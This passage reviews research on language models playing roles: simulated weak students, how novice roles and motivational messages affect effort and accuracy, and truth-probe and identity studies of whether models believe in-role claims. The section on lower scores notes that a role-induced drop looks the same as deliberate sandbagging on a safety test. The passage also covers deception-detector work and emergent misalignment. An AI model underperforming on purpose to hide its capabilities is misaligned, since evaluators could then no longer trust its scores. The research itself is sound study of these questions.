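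Senthil Kumar and colleagues give an example of a weak student's answer in which the simulated student has to work out the age of a girl's father, who is five times as old as she is. After some hesitation, the student correctly works out that the girl is 9 and that it must add five nines, but gets 44 instead of 45. The method is right and only the last sum is wrong, whereas a real pupil who struggles with word problems may not find the method at all.

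Balog and Bakken randomly changed some of the models' correct answers to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. The correlation between how often simulated and real pupils got each question right was then only 0.22 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of real pupils.

Limiting what the models could see worked better for matching the pupils' scores. Each model first noted down at most four facts from the text, then answered from these notes with the text removed. This brought all six models to within 3 to 13 points of the pupils' average. But the correlation for individual questions was only 0.22 to 0.38, below the 0.41 for random guessing. Guessing probably correlates this well because some questions required ticking every correct box and no others. These questions were the hardest for the pupils, and a guesser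 seldom gets them right.

Models also have trouble judging which questions students will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each would be. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and real students' results averaged 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Asking the models to judge as a weak, average or strong student had erratic effects. Averaging the estimates from these roles and the ordinary prompt raised the correlation to 0.35, but averaging several noisy estimates often helps even when the roles add no information.

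Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions. The models' errors matched the students' difficulties even less closely than the models' difficulty estimates did, and the models kept most of their ability when they answered as weak students.

### Prediction and training

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-397B to predict what a particular student would do next, rather than telling it to be a student. From the student's earlier answers, the model infers what the student probably knows and where they are likely to go wrong, then writes an answer within those limits. Knowing the right solution helps, because the model can identify where the student will depart from it. This method leaves all of the model's knowledge in place, so it should not help much if that knowledge is the main obstacle.

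In one problem, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The round trip of 600 metres takes 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12 metres a minute. The system predicted that a real student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The student did get the problem wrong, while three versions of ordinary role-play all produced the correct answer, 12.

With ordinary role-play, the model gave nearly every student the same score. It scored around 50% on Chinese third-grade mathematics, where real pupils averaged 83%, and around 82% on a Brazilian secondary-school science exam, where real students averaged 39%. The prediction method gave averages of 83% and 38%, and it ranked students by ability much better than role-play on both tests, even when the role-play prompt included the same student profile.

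The method was weaker at predicting individual answers. On the Chinese test, it correctly predicted whether the student was right or wrong 75% of the time, but predicting "right" every time would have been correct 83% of the time. On the Brazilian exam, it was correct 63% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "wrong". In tutoring conversations, though, Jiang and colleagues found that it reproduced students' errors, with the same kind of knowledge, step and cause, 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best role-play method.

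Another approach is to train the model on learners' records. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on records from many learners, then trained a separate copy on each individual's records. This produced simulators of 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. In all three subjects, the simulators were more faithful to the learners than GPT-5.4 prompted to play the same people.

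In chess, they chose the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia2, a model trained on human games that accounts for a player's skill level. Much of the gain over GPT-5.4 may therefore come from learning how people play chess in general, and less from learning about the individual. GPT-5.4's low figure doesn't necessarily show competence leakage, since a model can miss a player's move by playing worse than the player as well as better.

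Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator switched to the correct answer after a tutor's explanation. In chess, their simulator did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This is useful for training a tutor, but a higher figure isn't always more realistic, because real students don't always understand an explanation the first time.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement between studies. Models often answer as well as usual when the prompt only names a novice role. In the experiment on stated confidence by Xu, Wen and colleagues, models reported low confidence when playing a layperson but answered about as accurately as in other roles. Scores tend to drop more when the prompt asks for mistakes. In the study by Srivatsa and colleagues, the most detailed prompt changed scores the most. It told the model to decide whether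 an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to choose the pupil's most likely wrong answer.

The same instruction affects models differently. When models played weak mathematics students, the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo and o1 hardly changed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 29. Training to reason at length may help a model keep its score, as with o1 and o3-mini, but all three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's score. Larger size can also help. When playing a fourth-grader in reading, Llama 3.1 8B fell from the 99.7th to the 77.9th percentile, while the 70B version stayed at the same percentile.

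The task probably matters too. The questions o4-mini did worse on in a role were at PhD level, where a model is often uncertain and a small change in the prompt can change its answer. Models are rarely uncertain about a short text for ten-year-olds that is included in the prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect at fourth-grade reading without the role and did worse with it.

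Researchers also define success differently. A model whose score falls from 98% to 79% has clearly responded to the role, but it has failed to imitate a pupil who would score 50%.

### What a lower score implies

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% of the word problems when playing a weak student revising its work, and 99% of the same problems with no role. The role lowered its performance, and anyone using Claude in that role would get mostly wrong answers, but the no-role result shows that it was still capable of solving at least 99% of the problems.

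The comparison is harder when more than the prompt has changed. A model answering from four remembered facts may fail because it lacks information, so an evaluator needs to restore the text as well as remove the role. Removing the prompt may also not be enough for a simulator trained on a learner's records.

Milička and colleagues warned that people might underestimate capable models when a prompt asks for a human-like character with human limits. The near-perfect scores of models playing fifth-graders in 2026 suggest that simply naming such a character often has little effect. But o4-mini did worse just because the prompt called it a layperson, so the risk is real for some models. From the score alone, no one could tell a result like Claude's 27% from that of a model instructed to underperform on a safety test.

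## Does a role change how hard a model tries?

A model may score lower in a novice role because it reasons more briefly, checks its work less or gives up sooner. Roles can change the length of a model's reasoning and answers, and a judge rates a model's work lower when the model has been told that the task is meaningless. But there is little direct evidence on whether a novice role lowers scores by reducing effort, because researchers have seldom changed only the role and measured both effort and accuracy.

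### Measures of effort

Researchers usually infer effort from the length of a model's reasoning, the number of attempts it makes, the time it works before stopping, or a judge's rating of the result. These measures are all indirect. A model's own ratings of its effort are indirect too, though they help predict failure.

The most common measure of effort is the number of tokens a model generates while reasoning. More tokens take more computation, but a long chain of reasoning may only mean that the problem is hard or that the model is repeating itself. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) sampled 25 answers per question from eight versions of open reasoning models, using competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. They sorted the answers into five groups by length and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.59, so longer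 answers were more often wrong. But the pattern depended on the settings. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation was positive on three of the four tests at low effort and strongly negative on all four at high effort.

Some of the extra length is waste. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models kept reasoning well after they first reached the correct answer and could then abandon it.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared attempts at the same visual puzzles to separate difficulty from persistence. Models tended to reason longer on puzzles that also took people longer. On the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas models reasoned longer when they failed. Failed reasoning also contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful reasoning of the same length. Each model tried each puzzle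 only once, so these comparisons are between different models. Still, if a role makes a model reason longer, the model may be more confused rather than more diligent.

Effort is also hard to measure by counting actions. Among people who failed these puzzles, the fastest quarter made a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter made a median of 79, so some gave up early and others failed after a lot of work. For a model, the time before stopping also depends on the speed of the servers and on any limit the evaluator sets.

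Chen and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from each one. Chen and colleagues count a token as "deep-thinking" if its prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The share of such tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with 0.61 for the best confidence measure. But this correlation doesn't prove that the share measures effort, since a model can try hard and still get the answer wrong. Evaluators also can't use the measure on models whose internals they can't access.

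### Motivation and judged effort

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models' statements about a task relate to their work on it. The researchers varied short messages, not roles. All five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) are old by the standards of late 2026.

Each model rated its motivation for 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. They depended heavily on the type of task, with high ratings for explaining code and low ratings for counting to a billion. The models also rated each task for interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. The first three formed a "want" factor and the last two an "able" factor, and both predicted overall motivation. A model's reported motivation therefore partly reflects how able it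 says it is.

To test whether a model's ratings matched its choices, the researchers drew 1,500 random pairs of tasks. They told the model to pick one task from a pair and carry it out, but stopped it once it had chosen. When a model chose the same task both times it was asked, it had rated that task, in a separate session, about 12 points higher on average than the other.

The models also did the tasks one at a time, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 7 for quality, completion, effort, consistency, creativity, attention to detail and relevance. The motivation a model reported before a task had a correlation of 0.33 with the average of these ratings, 0.31 with the effort rating and 0.18 with the length of the answer.

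These correlations don't show that motivation improves a model's work, because the tasks included 169 that involved physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse. A model could report low motivation for these tasks and also do badly on them simply because it can't or won't do them. Some ratings also seem to describe people instead of the model. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which survey participants expected of humans but not of AI.

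The messages are a better test because the task stays the same. Nahum and colleagues put one of ten short messages before each task. Some offered a $1,000 reward, threatened punishment or gave encouragement, and two called the task meaningless or futile. In the choice test, models picked the task with the reward 81% of the time and the one with the threat 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a task with no message. They picked the task called futile only 12.5% of the time.

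Messages meant to motivate raised the models' reported motivation, but their effects on the work were uneven. Calling the task meaningless lowered judged effort, overall performance and answer length in all the models. The futility message had a similar effect, but the result is hard to interpret because the message told the model both that the task was probably too difficult for it and that there was "no point in trying hard". A model that then did less may have lowered its estimate of its own ability, or it may have taken the message as an instruction.

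The judge, GPT-4o, didn't separate effort from quality well either. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.81, so it may have inferred effort from how good an answer looked.

### Encouragement and criticism

A model can claim less ability without becoming less accurate. In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied deep-thinking tokens) tested 18 messages on GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna: six encouraging, six provocative ("Show me the right answer") and six critical. The messages were meant to change self-efficacy, which in psychology means a person's belief that they can do a task.

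Encouraging messages raised GPT-3.5's self-efficacy score and critical ones lowered it. Its average accuracy on nine hard reasoning tasks rose slightly with all three kinds of message tested, but much of the gain came from one task, keeping track of seven objects as people swap them.

| Message | All nine tasks | Seven objects | Other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 20.4% | 61.1% |
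| Encouraging | 60.0% | 33.4% | 63.3% |
| Provocative | 58.4% | 41.0% | 60.6% |
| Critical | 58.5% | 36.3% | 61.3% |

On the other eight tasks, encouragement added about two points, and criticism made almost no difference even though it lowered the model's self-efficacy score. GPT-3.5's largest gain was 34 points on the seven-objects task, but this was the result for the best of six provocative messages, chosen after the results were known.

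Greater effort may not explain the gains on that task. LLaMA 2 scored 2.4% on it without a message, far below the 14% expected from guessing among seven options. With messages, it scored between 11.6% and 14.5%, about the level of guessing. The messages may simply have led the model to give an answer the scorer could read. The study also compared the messages only with the bare task, so adding any sentence, even a neutral one, might have had a similar effect.

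### Rewards, threats and answer keys

Tests scored against an answer key avoid the problems of a judge, and they give little support to the idea that pressure or praise reliably improves performance. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional prefixes changed average accuracy very little, because small gains on some tasks and models cancelled small losses on others. Accuracy was especially stable on arithmetic and medical questions and varied more on questions about social situations. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), the largest average change was a gain of 2.2% from encouragement written by people, while expressions of insecurity made almost no difference.

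The effect of politeness is just as unpredictable. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that being polite to the model sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it. The same Wharton School group later tested expert roles.

One small experiment found a much larger effect from threats. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, on four tasks with five runs each. The model passed all the hidden tests in 9 of 20 runs with a threatening message and 1 of 20 with a calm one. A message about approval also led to 9 passes, so fear of punishment is not needed to explain the gain. With only four tasks, a change on one or two could account for most of the difference.

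Emotion has a more consistent effect when it is in the wording of the problem. *TEMPER* (2026) reworded mathematical and science questions in emotional language without changing their content, which lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points across 18 models. Rewriting the questions in neutral language recovered much of the loss. This suggests that emotional wording makes a problem harder to process, which could lower a model's accuracy even if it tries just as hard.

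The judged and objective results don't necessarily conflict. A longer, more elaborate answer can get a higher score from a judge, but not on a multiple-choice question. The clearest changes in judged effort also came from telling models the work was meaningless or futile, while the tests with answer keys mostly used emotional or encouraging messages.

### Roles and the length of reasoning

Few experiments change only the role and measure both reasoning length and accuracy. The study of real chat requests by Ji and colleagues comes close, but it measured the length of the visible answers rather than the reasoning behind them. Longer answers account for part of the gain in judged depth. In the Qwen models, the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points on a five-point scale when the researchers compared only pairs of answers of similar length. The gain also varied with the judge. On the same 200 pairs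 of answers, it was 0.35 points with Qwen3.5-397B as the judge and 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Ji and colleagues found that models followed the user's formatting requirements less carefully when given a role, which is evidence against the idea that a role makes a model try harder in general. The role seems to redirect the model's work towards sounding like an expert. Xiao and colleagues also found that expert roles produced longer answers, and they linked the gain in depth to a change in style.

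A novice role may leave a model's work almost unchanged. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open reasoning models on 1,568 exam questions in six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. When the prompt only named the role, each model's average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of its accuracy with no role. A judge also rated the reasoning highly coherent, so the models were evidently still working through the problems.

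That changed when the prompt told the models to reply "idk" to questions beyond the role's ability. Accuracy on those questions fell from 90% to 43% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 84% to 37% for Gemma 4 E4B, but barely changed for OLMo-3-7B. Another method forbade using knowledge beyond the role and began the model's reply with a reminder of who it was playing. On one algebra question, Qwen worked out the full solution when told only that it was a kindergartener. With the added restriction and reminder, it wrote "too hard for me" and did no calculation. It clearly did less work, but the prompt had told it to stop. This method had its largest effect on OLMo, whose accuracy on questions beyond the role fell from 81% to 25%. However, OLMo's accuracy also fell from 88% to 51% on questions the role should be able to answer.

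A role can make a model reason longer when the role's description calls for it. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (Mou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that roles designed to encourage repeated checking and delayed conclusions increased reasoning tokens by about 1.5 to 7 times in four commercial models.

Role text can also shorten a model's output. In *Input-Time Scaling*, Huang and Guo (2025) fine-tuned models on about 1,000 worked problems, with or without a character description attached to each, and tested them both ways. Adding a description during testing shortened Qwen2.5-32B's output on average. In the versions trained without descriptions, it also lowered average accuracy, by about 1 point with one training set and 1 to 8 points with the other. But when descriptions were present in both training and testing, shorter output often went with higher accuracy. Shorter output therefore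 looks like reduced effort in the versions trained without descriptions and like efficiency in those trained with them, so length alone can't show which it is.

### Roles and limits on computation

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of reasoning task at all three settings. The setting had little effect on accuracy. It hardly changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model can reason, while training determines how much it reasons within that limit. The tasks came from experiments on people and many needed little reasoning, so the setting may matter more on harder problems.

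Changing the effort setting also has little effect on other models in some tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that higher settings did not significantly change performance on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced exactly 10 output tokens per answer at the low and medium settings, and often at the high one, so it was probably answering without reasoning.

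A token limit affects a model only if the model would otherwise exceed it. If a model needs 300 tokens for a problem, raising its limit from 1,000 to 10,000 changes nothing. A role that encourages checking could make the model use 600 tokens under either limit. To measure the role's effect, an evaluator therefore needs to keep the limit fixed and high enough that the model seldom reaches it.

The evaluator can then limit the model's reasoning to test whether less reasoning explains a lower score. Suppose a model averages 1,000 reasoning tokens and gets 80 of 100 questions right as an assistant, but averages 400 tokens and gets 60 right as a layperson. The evaluator removes the role and stops the model's reasoning at 400 tokens. If it gets 78 right, shorter reasoning probably accounts for little of the layperson's lower score, and the model may be making mistakes to fit the role. If it gets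 only 60 right, shorter reasoning could explain the whole drop, but this result is less conclusive because cutting a model off midway can lower its score more than letting it finish early.

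## Does a model believe what it says about itself in a role?

When a model playing a layperson says it has a 30% chance of solving a problem, it may only be voicing the character while still representing the problem as easy, or the prompt may have changed what it treats as true. Its answer would be the same in either case, so researchers have examined models' internal activations during role-play and tested whether models stand by what they say. For roles that come from a prompt, the evidence mostly suggests that the model is only voicing the character. But nearly all of this evidence concerns facts about the world or the model's name, not its abilities.

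Both readings could also be right about different things. Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, a simulated layperson might have a quasi-belief, lasting only as long as the conversation, that it is bad at physics. Researchers can test the narrower questions of whether a claim made in a role comes with internal changes and whether it guides what the model does next.

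### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues used fifteen characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference between them should come from the character.

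The researchers trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1. They then changed the model in five ways, and repeated the main tests on Qwen 3 8B:

- **Prompting.** A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples.** The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name.
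- **Role fine-tuning.** The model trained on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training.** The model learned to prefer answers that fitted a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained on self-descriptions in character.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, made the model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This version played no historical character and served as a comparison.

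The models took on the roles. With the system prompt, Llama answered as the character every time the researchers asked about its identity. It did so 98.4% of the time after role fine-tuning, but only 50.4% of the time with 32 examples.

The probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have believed than to those it would have rejected, relative to their scores without the role. This was true for all 15 characters under both prompting and role fine-tuning. But the believed falsehoods still scored below the range of true statements. After role fine-tuning, they averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would also have accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the average for believed falsehoods by only 0.05.

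In Llama, some of the difference between the two kinds of falsehood came from reading about any historical person. Examples describing other characters' lives produced about three quarters of the effect, and neutral encyclopaedia facts produced more than a third. In Qwen, only the right character's biography had a positive effect.

The researchers also tested how firmly the models held the false claims. They wrote a claim into the model's previous reply and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for the three trained versions of Llama:

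| Training | Rise in probe score for false statements | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The role-fine-tuned model defended 64.9% of the true statements that its character accepted, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character, which looks like performance. The effect of character training went beyond performance, since it also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

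The probe figures in the table are hard to compare directly. The emergent misalignment figure comes from statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two come from statements of outdated beliefs. The character training figure also comes from layer 30, where, in a separate check, a probe trained on plain text failed to separate true from false statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe did work, character training raised the scores of believed falsehoods by 0.20 more than those of rejected ones. Character training therefore probably did change the model's representation of truth, but the size of that change relative to the effect of emergent misalignment is uncertain.

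The probe and the challenge test agreed somewhat on individual statements. Role-playing models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score only weakly predicts whether a model will defend a particular claim.

### What a truth probe can establish

A probe shows that a model's activations contain information that separates two sets of examples. As *Don't Ask* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the model uses that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

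Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, rather than whether it is true. Darwin's errors were respectable science for decades, so they may sound more plausible than a random falsehood. But the probe was not tracking what the character would say. A second probe, trained to separate falsehoods the character believed from those it rejected, used an almost unrelated direction in the activations.

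Probes are also sensitive to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that the sentences around a statement often changed a probe's output even when they had no bearing on whether the statement was true. There may also be more than one direction for truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent proposal that some truth directions work across many subjects and others in only one.

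The most serious challenge comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers to yes/no questions, and took its scores as the model processed its own "Yes" or "No". When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly, the scores reversed, so that false answers looked factual. The probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate to give, so the researchers trained a new one that could separate factual from false answers both with and without the opposite-day instruction.

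The new probe's scores also reversed, but only for questions about the topic of the conversation. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Before the replay, the probe scored "No" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. Afterwards, it scored "Yes" higher, while its scores for basic science questions hardly changed. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores flipped each time the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model changed the scores much less.

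Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, since a settled belief would not reverse each time the speaker changed. If they are right, playing a role can change a probe's reading as well as the model's words, so the probe is not an independent check on what the model says in a role. A high truth score for "I can't do algebra" might then mean only that the statement fits the role.

The two studies used different models and different kinds of role. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used short descriptions of a character and claims about settled science. Lampinen and colleagues used whole conversations and, for consciousness, claims about the model itself, which may be easier to change. In a second conversation, a chatbot talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After this conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general factual questions, and from 90.0% to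 63.3% on questions about its identity, such as whether it is a large language model.

Claims about ability raise a further difficulty because their truth depends on who "I" refers to. When a model plays a child, "I can solve this equation" may be false of the child and true of the model, whereas "The aether transmits light" is false whoever says it. Confidence estimates given in a role have the same ambiguity. A probe trained on facts about the world can't resolve it, and Sturgeon and colleagues did not test any statements about what the model could do.

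### Being told "you are" and being told "pretend"

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case in which a prompt may have changed what a model believed about itself. The researchers wanted examples of a model lying to test methods of detecting deception, so they used a system prompt that told Google's Gemini it was Qwen, a rival model. The prompt stated this plainly, with wording like "You are a helpful AI assistant" followed by a name and a developer. Gemini then called itself Qwen, which would seem to be a lie, though Gemini may have believed it.

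The researchers found it very hard to make Gemini give up the new identity. It did so only after long questioning and convincing evidence that it should ignore the statement, or after contrived prompts similar to jailbreaks.

When a prompt told Gemini "Pretend you are" or "Act like you are" Qwen, it identified itself as Gemini again after a simple follow-up: "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" The same follow-up almost always ended the role when a prompt had cast the model in an elaborate scene, for example as a secret service agent under the White House. It also worked for obviously fictional characters and political figures, even without the word "pretend". Smith and colleagues conclude that a plain statement that it was Qwen changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was a mistake and not a lie.

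Another explanation is that Gemini was just following its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reject this because the "pretend" prompt was also a system prompt, and Gemini dropped that identity easily. But the follow-up question applies differently to the two prompts. A model told to pretend has a role to stop playing, whereas an obedient model told simply that it is Qwen would keep calling itself Qwen whatever it believed. A fairer test would use a follow-up that contradicts both prompts equally, such as "Your instructions give the wrong name. Who trained you?" The researchers also describe part of this evidence as anecdotal and warn that the effect may be specific to certain models.

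A model has little evidence of its own name beyond its prompt and training. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no system prompt, which version of Claude they were. Both answered Claude 2.0, though the question implied that they were Claude. A model may therefore readily accept a plausible statement about its identity. It should be able to reject a false statement about its abilities more easily, because it can attempt the task.

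Lehr and colleagues also found that an assigned identity affects more than the name a model gives. They had models pair good and bad words with the names of AI systems. When a system prompt told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 94.3% of pairings. When the prompt told it that it was Gemini, this fell to 0.2%. The effect extended to judgements of quality. GPT-4o rated the safety of a proposed medical chatbot on a seven-point scale, and the description named the model that powered it:

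| GPT-4o's assigned identity | Rating if GPT powers the chatbot | Rating if Gemini powers it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

This comes closer to self-assessment than the name does, since the model is rating a product built on the model it has just been told it is. The researchers tried to rule out role-play by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the preference. That is weak evidence against role-play, because a character trying to be neutral can still be biased, just as a person can. They did not compare "You are Gemini" with "Pretend you are Gemini", which would have tested the point more directly.

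The difference in wording matters for studies of ability. "You are a small model that often makes mistakes" is a plausible claim about an AI system, while "pretend you are a four-year-old" is openly a request for fiction. If Smith and colleagues are right, the first prompt could change a model's estimate of itself, while the second could change only its performance. Nobody appears to have compared the two in an experiment on stated confidence.

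### How one word can change an answer

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how a role word affects answers to MMLU questions. They gave small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, identities such as "good student" and "bad student", so that two prompts differed by a single word.

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Suppose the model answers a question correctly as a good student and wrongly as a bad one. The researchers run the "bad student" prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its output from the "good student" run. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that component carries some of the role's effect. They measured the change in the correct answer's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, relative to the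 average change for all four options:

$$\Delta_r = \bigl[\ell_{\text{correct}}(P) - \ell_{\text{correct}}(C)\bigr] - \bigl[\bar{\ell}_{ABCD}(P) - \bar{\ell}_{ABCD}(C)\bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the patched run and $C$ is the unpatched one. If patching raises the correct answer's logit by 0.6 and the average logit of all four answers by 0.2, then $\Delta_r$ is 0.4.

The largest effects came from early layers that process each token separately and from attention layers in the middle of the network, which move information between tokens. The early layers seem to turn the role word into a richer description, which the attention layers then use to shape the answer. Patching the first of the early layers at the role word alone had almost the same effect as patching that layer everywhere in the prompt.

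The role had very little effect overall. Negatively described identities lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.27 percentage points compared with positively described ones. The patching experiments used only questions on which the role had changed the result, so they show how a role changes a result but not how often. They also can't show whether the model lowered its view of itself or was acting, because in both cases it would have to read the word "bad" and pass that information on.

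### Characters who know too much

A model's knowledge often turns up in the speech of a character it plays, which we would not expect if the role made the model lose track of what it knows. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters. They asked each character whether it knew of something outside its time or world. In a separate run, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" among the options.

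GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing of the thing 86.9% of the time but declined to answer the factual question only 45.2% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, at 94.0% and 64.4%. The denial rates may make the models look better than they are, because the right answer was always "No" and a model could score 100% by always saying it.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, October 2026) avoided that problem. In a typical scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two people say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model playing the character sees the sentence and a record of which languages the character speaks. A companion then asks what the two people said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that use the scene's own hidden fact and subtracted the share that use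 the twin's.

| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech out of earshot |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models of up to 40 billion parameters (average) | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |

When Zhang asked out of character, most models that had leaked the fact correctly answered that the character could not have heard or understood it, so they had read the scene correctly. When the prompt told them to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much, which suggests that they were writing as an all-knowing narrator. This fits the idea that a role adds a character without removing the model's own knowledge, although Zhang did not examine the models' activations.

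The best proprietary models withheld what the speech meant when their character couldn't understand it, but used that information in about 99% of replies when the character could, so they clearly had it. A strong model's "I don't know" in a role is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't know. Whether a model keeps to its role can also depend on small details. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data, and a combination of such changes took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. High reasoning effort cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for unknown languages from 26.0 to 3.0.

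### Has anyone probed self-assessed ability across roles?

No published study appears to have trained a probe for how capable a model judges itself to be and then checked whether the reading changes with the role. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They placed one of two sentences before school-level mathematics problems: "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" or "You are a small model that often makes mistakes." They then trained a probe for "self-assessed capability" to identify, from the model's activations, which sentence it had been given. The probe was right 80% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 100% in two larger Qwen models.

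The labels for this probe came from the prompts, not from the model's own judgments, so a program that searched for the word "expert" would also be right every time. The researchers argue that the probes detect real internal states because they also worked on factual questions from a different test, averaging 81% accuracy across six such properties in the Qwen models. But those questions came with the same kinds of introductory sentence, so a probe that recognised the wording would also work on them.

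*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) checks for this problem by trying to predict a model's behaviour from only the words and length of the question and answer. These predictions were little better than chance, so the paper's probes must have picked up something more. A probe for the expert and small-model prompts would fail this check, because the words alone identify the prompt.

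Li and colleagues also pushed Qwen3-14B's activations along the probe's direction, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 44%. If the result holds, the direction affects performance. However, 25% is very low for this test, on which the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 75% of a sample of questions right. The percentages also match 4 and 7 correct answers out of 16, the number of questions in another of the paper's steering experiments, so the gain may be only three questions.

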